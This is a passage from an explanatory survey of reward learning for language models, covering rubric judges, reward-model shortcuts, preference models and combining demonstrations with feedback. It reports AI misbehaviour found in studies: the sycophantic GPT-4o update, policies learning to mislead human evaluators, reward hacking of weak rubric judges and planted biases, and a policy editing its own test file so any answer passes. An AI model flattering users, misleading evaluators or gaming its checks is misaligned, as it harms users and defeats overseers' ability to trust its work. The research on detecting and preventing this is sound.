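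Yu and colleagues trained their judge to apply rubrics to answers about images. Several leading models marked each training answer, and the judge learned to match the median mark for each criterion. It reached 95.0% accuracy on new examples. When a criterion has a definite correct value, such as a time or a list, the judge only extracts the value from the policy's answer, and a program checks it. The judge isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A rubric for condolence letters could likewise have a program check the spelling of the father's name and the judge assess the letter's warmth.

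Meta's researchers studied whose answers a judge should learn from. Their method, RLLM, appears in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* and in a shorter account, Facebook Research's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*. It has four steps:

1. Sample answers from the policy before training it.
2. Have a teacher model score them.
3. Train the judge to reason about each answer and give the same score as the teacher, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
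4. Train the policy on the judge's scores.

In one study, researchers trained three 32-billion-parameter judges for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. One learned from the policy's own answers, another from a weaker model's answers and the third from a stronger model's. All three became more accurate on new answers from the model they had learned from, but only the first judge's improvement carried over to the policy. A developer who picks a judge by its score on a public benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one.

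The judge's ability matters too. Training made the 32-billion-parameter judge ten percentage points more accurate, but a judge the same size as the policy gained nothing from training on its own answers. These tests mostly used problems with correct answers. On open-ended requests, where language models judged the results, RLLM matched or beat training with an ordinary reward model.

Step 1 uses answers from the untrained policy, so the judge could become outdated as the policy changes. This happened to Christiano and colleagues' reward models.

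### What developers have disclosed

Public documents from 2026 show that developers use judges to train major models, but the documents vary in detail. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the number of rankings Claude makes nor the algorithm that learns from them. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model also describes rubric grading. Meta and Huawei, where Yu and colleagues work, have published their methods in much more detail. Their results come from experiments on openly available Qwen models, though, and don't show what either company uses in its products.

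## How rewards learned from feedback go wrong

Errors can enter a reward learned from feedback at three points. People may prefer the worse answer, a reward model may predict their choices from the wrong features, and a rubric may omit a fault or the judge may misapply the rubric. The right fix depends on where the error entered. Collecting more comparisons won't help if the raters all like flattery, nor will a better judge if the rubric leaves out accuracy.

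### Ratings from the person being flattered

If raters like answers that agree with them, training on their ratings can encourage sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. The risk is probably greater when the raters are users than when they are contractors, because a contractor who reads advice about a stranger's family quarrel has no stake in who was right.

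On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it initially assessed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed.

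Adding a reward based on users' ratings can change which answer the policy learns to give. Suppose a user asks whether to send his brother an angry letter after their father's funeral. The main reward scores advice to wait one point above praise for the letter, while users' ratings score the praise two points higher. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, advice to wait leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If they have 40%, praise leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so the policy learns to praise the letter.

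OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions. A trial like this is weak evidence when users' approval is also part of the reward, because a model that has learned to please people will do well on both. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over this kind of behaviour even when trial results look good. OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

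### Wrong answers that persuade

Raters may also approve a bad answer because they can't find the mistake in it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on raters' approval makes such mistakes harder to find.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one version against a reward model that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments, and another against a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, the policy wrote Python programs and earned a reward if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward was meant to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program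 in a pilot study.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged arguments had three minutes per answer and could read the story. The ten who judged programs had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

| Training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
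|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

After training, the share of correct answers had barely changed, but the policy's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds, against 540), so they were not putting in less effort.

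Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for the first task. During training, the code cut every story to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models were not given the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score an argument only on how it sounded.

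Chandna and colleagues retrained the policy against the general reward model with a newer language model, the full stories and room to reason, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they repeated this run with the stories cut short for the policy and hidden from the reward model, as in the original code, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result.

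The two new runs differed only in how much of the story the policy and the reward model saw, so access to the text accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the other policies or repeat the human evaluations. The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

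The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is better evidence about training in which the reward is assigned without access to the facts. In reply to criticism, Wen and colleagues said this setup was deliberate because real raters often lack the time to check, although their paper doesn't mention it. Rewards for open-ended writing are often assigned this way. For example, the critic that learned from real grant abstracts could not check whether the mouse studies had taken place.

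### Misreading what a comparison means

A learner can also infer the wrong reward from perfectly sensible choices, if it has the wrong idea of what people were comparing. When people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2).

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that comparing clips by total reward ignores where each clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car avoiding a crash but getting scraped. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape lowers the reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

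Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which is how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

regret = value of the start − (total reward in the clip + value of the end),

where the value of a position is the most reward that anyone could still collect from it. Suppose every step costs one point and the goal is five steps away, so the start has a value of −5. Two steps towards the goal end at a value of −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from it end at −7, and the regret is 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

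Under the usual model, comparisons also can't distinguish a penalty of one point per step from a bonus of one point per step when the two clips are equally long, because the difference cancels. But the penalty makes the best policy head for the goal, while the bonus makes it avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They also asked people recruited online to compare clips from a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than total reward did and led to policies that suited people better. The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which is less likely outside their own field.

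For two complete answers to the same prompt, the two models make identical predictions, because both answers start in the same place and nothing follows them. This mistake therefore doesn't affect the usual comparisons of condolence letters, but it may affect comparisons of replies within a conversation. Suppose one reply asks whether the family is religious and another offers a generic letter straight away. A rater who thinks ahead may prefer the question because it will lead to a better letter. If the reward is learned as if she valued the question for itself, a policy trained to maximise reward over the whole conversation could keep asking questions.

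### Shortcuts in the reward model

Even when people choose well, a reward model can learn to predict their choices from a feature that is only correlated with quality. Suppose raters like letters that recall a particular memory, and these letters are usually longer, so raters choose the longer letter 70% of the time. A reward model that has learned to predict choices only from length then gives longer letters higher rewards, and with a weak KL penalty the best policy writes them almost every time, as it did with the secular letters. The policy can lengthen letters by adding clichés, and then longer letters are no longer more likely to recall a particular memory.

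Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call such features shortcuts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They found that an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and less strongly with tone and sycophancy.

Results on RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle differences in content and style, suggest how much shortcuts matter. One ordinary reward model picked the better answer in 90.7% of the easy pairs but only 34.5% of the hard ones, where guessing would get 50%. A model that does so much worse than guessing must be responding to something more common in the worse answers.

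To correct for several shortcuts at once, Ye, Zheng and Zhang measure features such as length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy, using simple counts for some and GPT-4o's ratings for others. Their method, PRISM, then minimises

−log σ(score gap − λ₁ × similarity) + λ₂ × Σ(correlation between score and feature)².

The similarity is close to 1 when two answers match on the measured features. The first term therefore requires a slightly wider gap between the scores of two letters of the same length and tone, which the reward model has to tell apart by some other difference. The second term penalises scores that rise or fall with any of the features across a batch of answers.

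PRISM brought the correlations with length, tone and sycophancy close to zero. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, another test of reward models, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. But it scored only 46.9% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, still below chance, so removing the measured shortcuts evidently left others in place. The correction can also remove too much. If letters with real memories in them are longer, a score that ignores length will be worse at recognising them. The measured features also included creativity and helpfulness, which a reward for writing should probably track.

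Length can also distort the final evaluation. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter policy on rubrics from an earlier method raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 27.7% to 40.0%. Statistically adjusting for length removed about three-quarters of that gain, leaving a rise from 28.9% to 31.9%. The same adjustment barely changed the gain for a 3-billion-parameter policy, so developers have to measure the effect of length each time.

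### A weak judge against three stronger ones

Rubrics are supposed to prevent shortcuts by stating what earns credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

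The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used. Before training, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of each.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier and looked only at criteria that the training judge had begun to credit in between. The exploitation rate is

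weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits.

Suppose the judge newly credits a condolence letter with recalling a memory (weight 5), offering help (3) and using the father's name (2). If every panel member agrees only that the letter recalls no memory, the rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. If the panel disagrees about a criterion, it doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

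| Training judge | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine under the weak judge, so the problem wasn't limited to small policies.

Some of that rise could occur without exploitation. A policy probably learns the easy criteria first, so real improvements become rarer and the judge's random errors make up more of the new credits. But random errors remove credits as well as adding them, so they can't explain why the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's levelled off. For the policy trained with the weak judge, the score on HealthBench, whose criteria doctors wrote, also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong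 judge, the score rose until the end of training.

### What the judges got wrong

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case and grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error, illustrated here with condolence letters:

- **Accepting part of a criterion (36.0%).** The rubric asks for a memory and for why it mattered, and the judge credits a letter that has only the memory.
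- **Reading in what isn't there (34.6%).** The rubric asks for an offer of help, and the judge infers one from "I'm thinking of you all".
- **Matching too loosely (29.4%).** The rubric asks for a particular memory, and the judge accepts a remark about the man's wonderful personality.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The grading instructions already told every judge to credit a criterion only if the answer met all of it, so repeating this is unlikely to be enough. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones might help with the first kind of error.

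### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs only the policy. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and then compute how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average, over these answers, of

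log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric.

If the policy typically gives a token a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40 ÷ 0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap of zero would mean that the policy writes the same way without the rubric as with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's writing with the rubric and without it.

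In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With a weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward did not show this change and was highest at or near the end of training. Each setting had only one training run, so it isn't yet clear how reliable the timing is.

### When the rubric leaves out the faults

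A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original medical policy with the one trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated both policies on a seven-point scale without the rubrics.

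| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. During training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

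People who write rubrics can easily list what a good answer should mention, but they struggle to foresee every way of spoiling it. For example, a rubric for a condolence letter might ask for a memory, an offer of help and a kind word about the family. A letter with six memories, four offers of help and a paragraph on each relative would get full marks, even though few grieving people would want to read it.

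This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy on rubrics with more weight on faults. No doctors took part in the overall comparison. But language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so that bias doesn't explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones.

As overall quality fell, the HealthBench score still rose under the strong judge, because 76.1% of its weight also goes to what an answer contains. This is a reason to be cautious about the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported. The self-internalization gap didn't reveal the decline either, and kept closing until the end. It measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is missing something.

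Overall quality still fell less with a stronger judge. Across all four runs, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science under the weak judge, compared with 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science under the strong one.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy discovers them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the biases themselves. One judge marked each answer against the rubric, and a second looked for a single irrelevant feature. The policy's reward was

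rubric score + 0.5 if the feature was present.

The features were particular words, blessings, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. The researchers tested each on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, using a 4-billion-parameter policy. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They counted it as starting at the step when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

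| Planted preference | Task | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Medical | 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means that good answers had the feature less often. The policy took longer to exploit features with low ratios, probably because training it towards better answers also trained it away from those features. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that an early check can miss a bias that the policy will exploit hundreds of steps later.

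Once hacking began, most features became at least 40 percentage points more common in answers within 100 steps. The fixed layout spread more slowly. The original model produced this layout only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The hacking also damaged real performance. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, and training with a bias towards self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy that had learned self-praise from instruction-following training scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewards self-praise.

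The researchers also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but isn't told which bias they planted. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down when the change began. The best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A planted bias is probably easier to find than a natural one, since a real judge has many biases at once and few of them add a fixed half-point to the score.

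### Attacking a rubric before training on it

A developer can also look for a rubric's gaps before the policy does. Yang and colleagues' method, RubricArmor, has language models attack and repair each rubric in turn:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious flaw.
2. The judge marks the answer against the rubric. If it gets full marks, a second judge checks that the flaw is real and substantially lowers the quality.
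3. A repairer revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new rubric catches the flaw and keeps the criteria that were already sound.

The process ends after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric checks the location too. If the task is a condolence letter, the attacker might write one that recalls one of the dead man's jokes in a way that mocks him.

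Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers, perhaps because some of the resulting criteria penalised good answers. The repaired rubrics were only slightly longer than the originals, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one benchmark.

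The researchers then trained three policies on rubrics for 2,000 real chatbot requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics, including every comparison that adjusted for length or style. Yang and colleagues describe this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. Some differences were small. The strongest policy's length-adjusted win rate was 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with rubrics written in one attempt.

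The method depends on the second judge recognising flaws. This is fairly easy for a factual error, such as an answer that puts Paris in Asia. But if the judge can't tell that a joke would hurt the family, the attack fails to expose the gap in the rubric, and the rubric is used in training with that gap still in it.

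## Using demonstrations and feedback on the same task

A critic trained on expert answers gives low scores to anything the policy does far more often than experts do, including things that look good. A judge can reject a poor answer even if experts often write that way. Researchers have compared the two on the same task and tried combining them.

### A judge that stays fixed and a critic that learns

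When Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write biomedical abstracts without naming the field, they also ran a version that replaced the critic with a judge. Both runs used the same 8-billion-parameter policy and instructions. They told the judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 with fixed weights, that the real abstracts were medical and biomedical. The judge compared each of the policy's abstracts with a real one and chose one as real. The policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge chose its abstract and 0 otherwise.

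The reward rose steadily, but the abstracts became more alike and never moved into biomedicine. At the end, 125 of 128 described studies of microplastics in Pacific oysters. Bou and colleagues print two abstracts from this run that earned full reward. Both open with the same words and describe oysters whose shells average 57.2 millimetres. With the critic, variety fell at first but returned to about its starting level, and almost all the abstracts were biomedical.

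Bou and colleagues also used Haiku, with different instructions, to classify the abstracts by field, and it could detect that the policy was writing outside biomedicine. The judge therefore didn't fail for lack of knowledge. When it had to pick the real abstract, it seems to have relied on something else, perhaps the dense statistics.

A critic that keeps learning gives this kind of collapse a low reward. If 98% of the policy's abstracts are about oysters but only 0.1% of real ones are, the optimal critic scores an oyster abstract at 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.98), or about 0.001. The judge, by contrast, evaluates each pair separately, so the thousandth oyster abstract can get as high a reward as the first.

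The runs also differed in other ways. The critic was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that read one abstract at a time, gave a graded score and had no instructions about the field. The judge had the advantage of a real abstract to compare against and the name of the field. But its verdicts were all-or-nothing, so GRPO had nothing to learn from when every abstract in a group won. Bou and colleagues didn't test a frozen copy of the critic. Ye and colleagues froze a critic in their own experiment, and the policy began exploiting it after about 300 steps, so updating the critic probably explains much of the difference.

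### Refusals learned from demonstrations

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) learned safety rewards from demonstrations and reported the results alongside those of training on comparisons. They took 1,000 harmful requests from each of seven categories, such as insults and crime. A language model wrote the demonstrations, each with a few short reasoning steps and a refusal. For each category, the researchers trained a reward model to score these refusals above the policy's own answers, then used GRPO to optimise the policy against it.

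The full method, DR-IRL, also multiplies each advantage by a weight. One part of the weight is

σ(δ) ÷ σ(average δ in the category),

where δ is 1 minus the similarity between the policy's answer and the demonstrated refusal. Prompts on which the policy is further from refusing therefore count for more. The other part depends on the reward gap between the demonstrations and the policy's answers, and is the same for every prompt in a category.

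The table shows scores on StrongReject, a test of harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. Higher is better. STAIR is an earlier method that also rewards safe reasoning steps.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| GRPO on comparison data | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| STAIR, on the same comparison data | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GRPO, reward from demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.60 |
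| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 0.88 |

With plain GRPO, demonstrations worked better than comparisons on both models. But the two were not tested on equal terms, because every demonstration was a refusal, while the comparison data covered helpfulness as well as safety. STAIR's result on Qwen2 also shows that comparisons can work far better than they did with plain GRPO.

The 0.28 gain from the weights on Qwen2 is puzzling, because the weights change how strongly each prompt affects the policy but never which of its answers the update favours. The gain of about 0.04 on Llama is plausible.

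Refusals are also unusually easy to demonstrate because a model can write good ones when instructed to. Getting a model to write condolence letters much better than its usual ones would be harder, so a developer would probably still need people to write those demonstrations.

### Multiplying the two rewards

*Right in the Right Way* trains a policy on both sources at once. In its method, VARL,

reward = task reward × D,

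where the task reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, and D is the critic's probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. Passing can mean satisfying a verifier or winning a judge's comparison.

The average reward is the share of answers that pass, multiplied by the critic's average score for those answers. Suppose a judge prefers an ornate condolence letter to the expert's and gives it 1, but the critic gives it 0.1 because experts rarely write that way. Adding the two rewards would give the letter 1.1 out of 2, whereas multiplying them gives 0.1 out of 1. Multiplying also removes the need to choose a weight for the critic. But a good letter gets nothing if the judge wrongly rejects it, however closely it resembles the experts' work.

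AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), wouldn't work in this product because it is negative when D is below 0.5. A passing answer with a D of 0.3 would earn −0.85 and a failing answer would earn 0, so the policy would learn to fail. D itself is never negative. With an optimal critic, its average over the policy's answers is

½ − ¼ × Σ (e − p)² ÷ (e + p),

where e and p are the probabilities that the experts and the policy give to each answer. This is highest when the policy matches the experts.

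The researchers also limited the critic's input. When given whole stories, the critic relied heavily on their length. The length of the policy's stories then swung widely, and the judge gave them lower scores. So the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite describe each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, and gave the critic only the description. For program repairs, they removed the policy's reasoning because the human repairs came without any.

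### Stories under a judge, a critic or both

The story experiment comes close to a direct comparison of feedback and demonstrations, because the task reward was a judge's preference. The researchers collected 25,000 popular stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on them, and then trained it further with each reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the model passed if Gemini preferred its story to the human one.

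For the final evaluation, GPT-5.5 compared the policies' stories with human ones. It also labelled 200 stories from each policy on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. Variety is the average entropy of these labels, and distance is how far the label frequencies are from those of human stories.

| Reward | Win rate against human stories | Variety | Distance from human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
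| Judge only | Slightly above 22% | Lowest | Largest |
| Critic only | Slightly above the starting model's | Preserved | Small |
| Both | 22%, up from 2% | Preserved | Small |

More than half of the judge-only policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. About 30% of the policy's stories were overwritten, which was rare in the other policies' stories. Adding the critic prevented most of these problems and lowered the win rate only slightly.

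A win rate of 22% still means losing almost four comparisons in five, and no human readers took part. The distance measure also favours the critic somewhat, because the descriptions it learned from covered tone and richness of description, which are among the 15 features. The critic also did not learn from demonstrations alone, since Reddit votes had selected the stories and Gemini's descriptions included an assessment of how engaging and original each one was.

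### Small repairs and a test the policy can edit

In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy repaired faulty Python programs. The demonstrations were about 22,000 human repairs, most of them small. With unit tests as the only reward, the policy became more accurate but rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. With only the critic, its edits stayed small but its accuracy didn't improve. Using both raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, with edits about as large as people's.

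One program used the wrong symbol for powers and stored the result of a sorting command that returns nothing. The SFT model corrected only the first mistake. The policy trained on unit tests alone rewrote the program and still got it wrong, while VARL's policy corrected both mistakes and changed nothing else. A critic can easily detect how much of a program has changed, but judging whether the program now works is much harder without running it.

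The third experiment used a flawed verifier. The policy had to combine numbers to reach a target, but it also returned the file that tested its answer and could edit that file so that any answer passed. About 10% of the demonstrations included this kind of cheating. When passing the test was the only reward, the policy stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of answers.

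The critic's formula helps explain this. About 10% of the demonstrations cheat, so if 90% of the policy's passing answers cheat, the optimal critic gives a cheating answer 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. In VARL's run, cheating rose briefly at around step 30 and then fell, as the formula would predict. When the researchers added the rewards instead of multiplying them, a cheating answer still earned credit for passing, and the results were worse. On program repair, adding or multiplying made little difference. The formula doesn't explain why cheating fell as low as 1%, though, because the critic should stop scoring honest answers higher once cheating falls to about 10%.

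Bou and colleagues removed every cheating solution from the references in their own version of this task and saw little cheating. They attribute the difference to the other experiment's initial SFT on examples that cheat. The critic may therefore have been reducing cheating that SFT had helped to cause.

They also tried multiplying a critic's score by a sound verifier's reward. This made almost no difference on multiplication problems (92.5%, against 93.8% with the verifier alone) or on their Countdown task. On chemical formulae, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 77.6%, about the same as with a critic of that size on its own. The product is zero for every wrong answer, so the critic's ability to rank wrong answers can't be the only reason it helped on that task.

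### Why demonstrations should come first

A developer can also use the two sources one after the other. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) did this for robots with a method called DemPref. DemPref assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the height of the robot's arm and its distance from an obstacle. Demonstrations give a rough estimate of the weights, and the algorithm then chooses comparisons to refine it.

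In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave weights as accurate as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. Three demonstrations improved the results further for driving and landing but worsened them for reaching, where good demonstrations are hard to produce and the extra ones made the algorithm more confident in the wrong weights.

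Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, explain why demonstrations should be collected before comparisons. The algorithm chooses the comparisons, and they carry more information if it chooses them after seeing the demonstration. It doesn't choose the demonstration, which therefore carries the same information whenever it arrives.

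Suppose a reader's ideal condolence letter is equally likely to be any multiple of 100 words from 100 to 800. A demonstration narrows this to two neighbouring lengths, and one comparison between them then identifies the ideal one. If the comparison comes first, the obvious one to make is between 400 and 500 words, which shows whether the ideal is in the lower or upper half of the range. The demonstration would have shown that anyway, so two lengths still remain after both.

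The order makes no difference if the comparisons are fixed in advance, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. The argument is also less secure for a long series of comparisons because, as Bıyık and colleagues note, picking the best next question each time doesn't guarantee the best series. In their simulations, one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons was consistently but only slightly better than the reverse order, and leaving out the demonstration did much more harm than reversing the order did.

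### Asking questions people can answer

DemPref originally chose comparisons whose answers were hardest to predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under this rule, two identical options make a perfect question. They instead maximise

uncertainty about the person's answer − average uncertainty if the true reward were known.

For two identical letters, both terms are 1 bit, so the question is worth nothing. If half of the plausible rewards clearly favour one letter and the rest clearly favour the other, the value is close to 1 − 0 = 1 bit. This measure separates pairs that nobody could rank from pairs whose ranking the algorithm hasn't learned. It also lets the algorithm stop when even the best remaining question would take more effort than its information is worth. In studies with 15 people using simulations and 12 using a real robot, participants found these questions easier.

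Palan and colleagues tested the original version of DemPref with 15 people and a real robot arm. Each person taught the robot to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person gave five demonstrations for IRL, and one demonstration plus 15 comparisons for DemPref. The researchers chose these amounts because a simulated teacher had done about equally well with either.

Real people struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and the robot trained by IRL often didn't even try to reach the goal. In several cases, IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle, which was closer in one of the test layouts. Participants significantly preferred DemPref's results (p = 0.02) but didn't find the method easier to use, partly because each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate.

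### The usual order for language models

Developers of language models usually follow the same order, running SFT on demonstrations before training on comparisons or a judge's scores. Because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the fine-tuned model, the demonstrations act as a first estimate, which the feedback then adjusts. SFT also affects which answers people compare, since the fine-tuned model generates them. This loosely resembles how DemPref chooses questions, and it fits Shaikh and colleagues' finding that comparing answers far from the desired style teaches little.

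In DemPref, though, demonstrations and comparisons both shape the reward estimate. After SFT, the demonstrations influence further training only through the starting model and the KL penalty. To test how well this preserves what the demonstrations taught, *Right in the Right Way* followed SFT with training on the task reward, setting the KL penalty's β to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. On stories, a higher β kept the writing closer to human work but held back the win rate. Even at 0.01, the stories were further from human writing than VARL's. With the flawed verifier, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time at every β.

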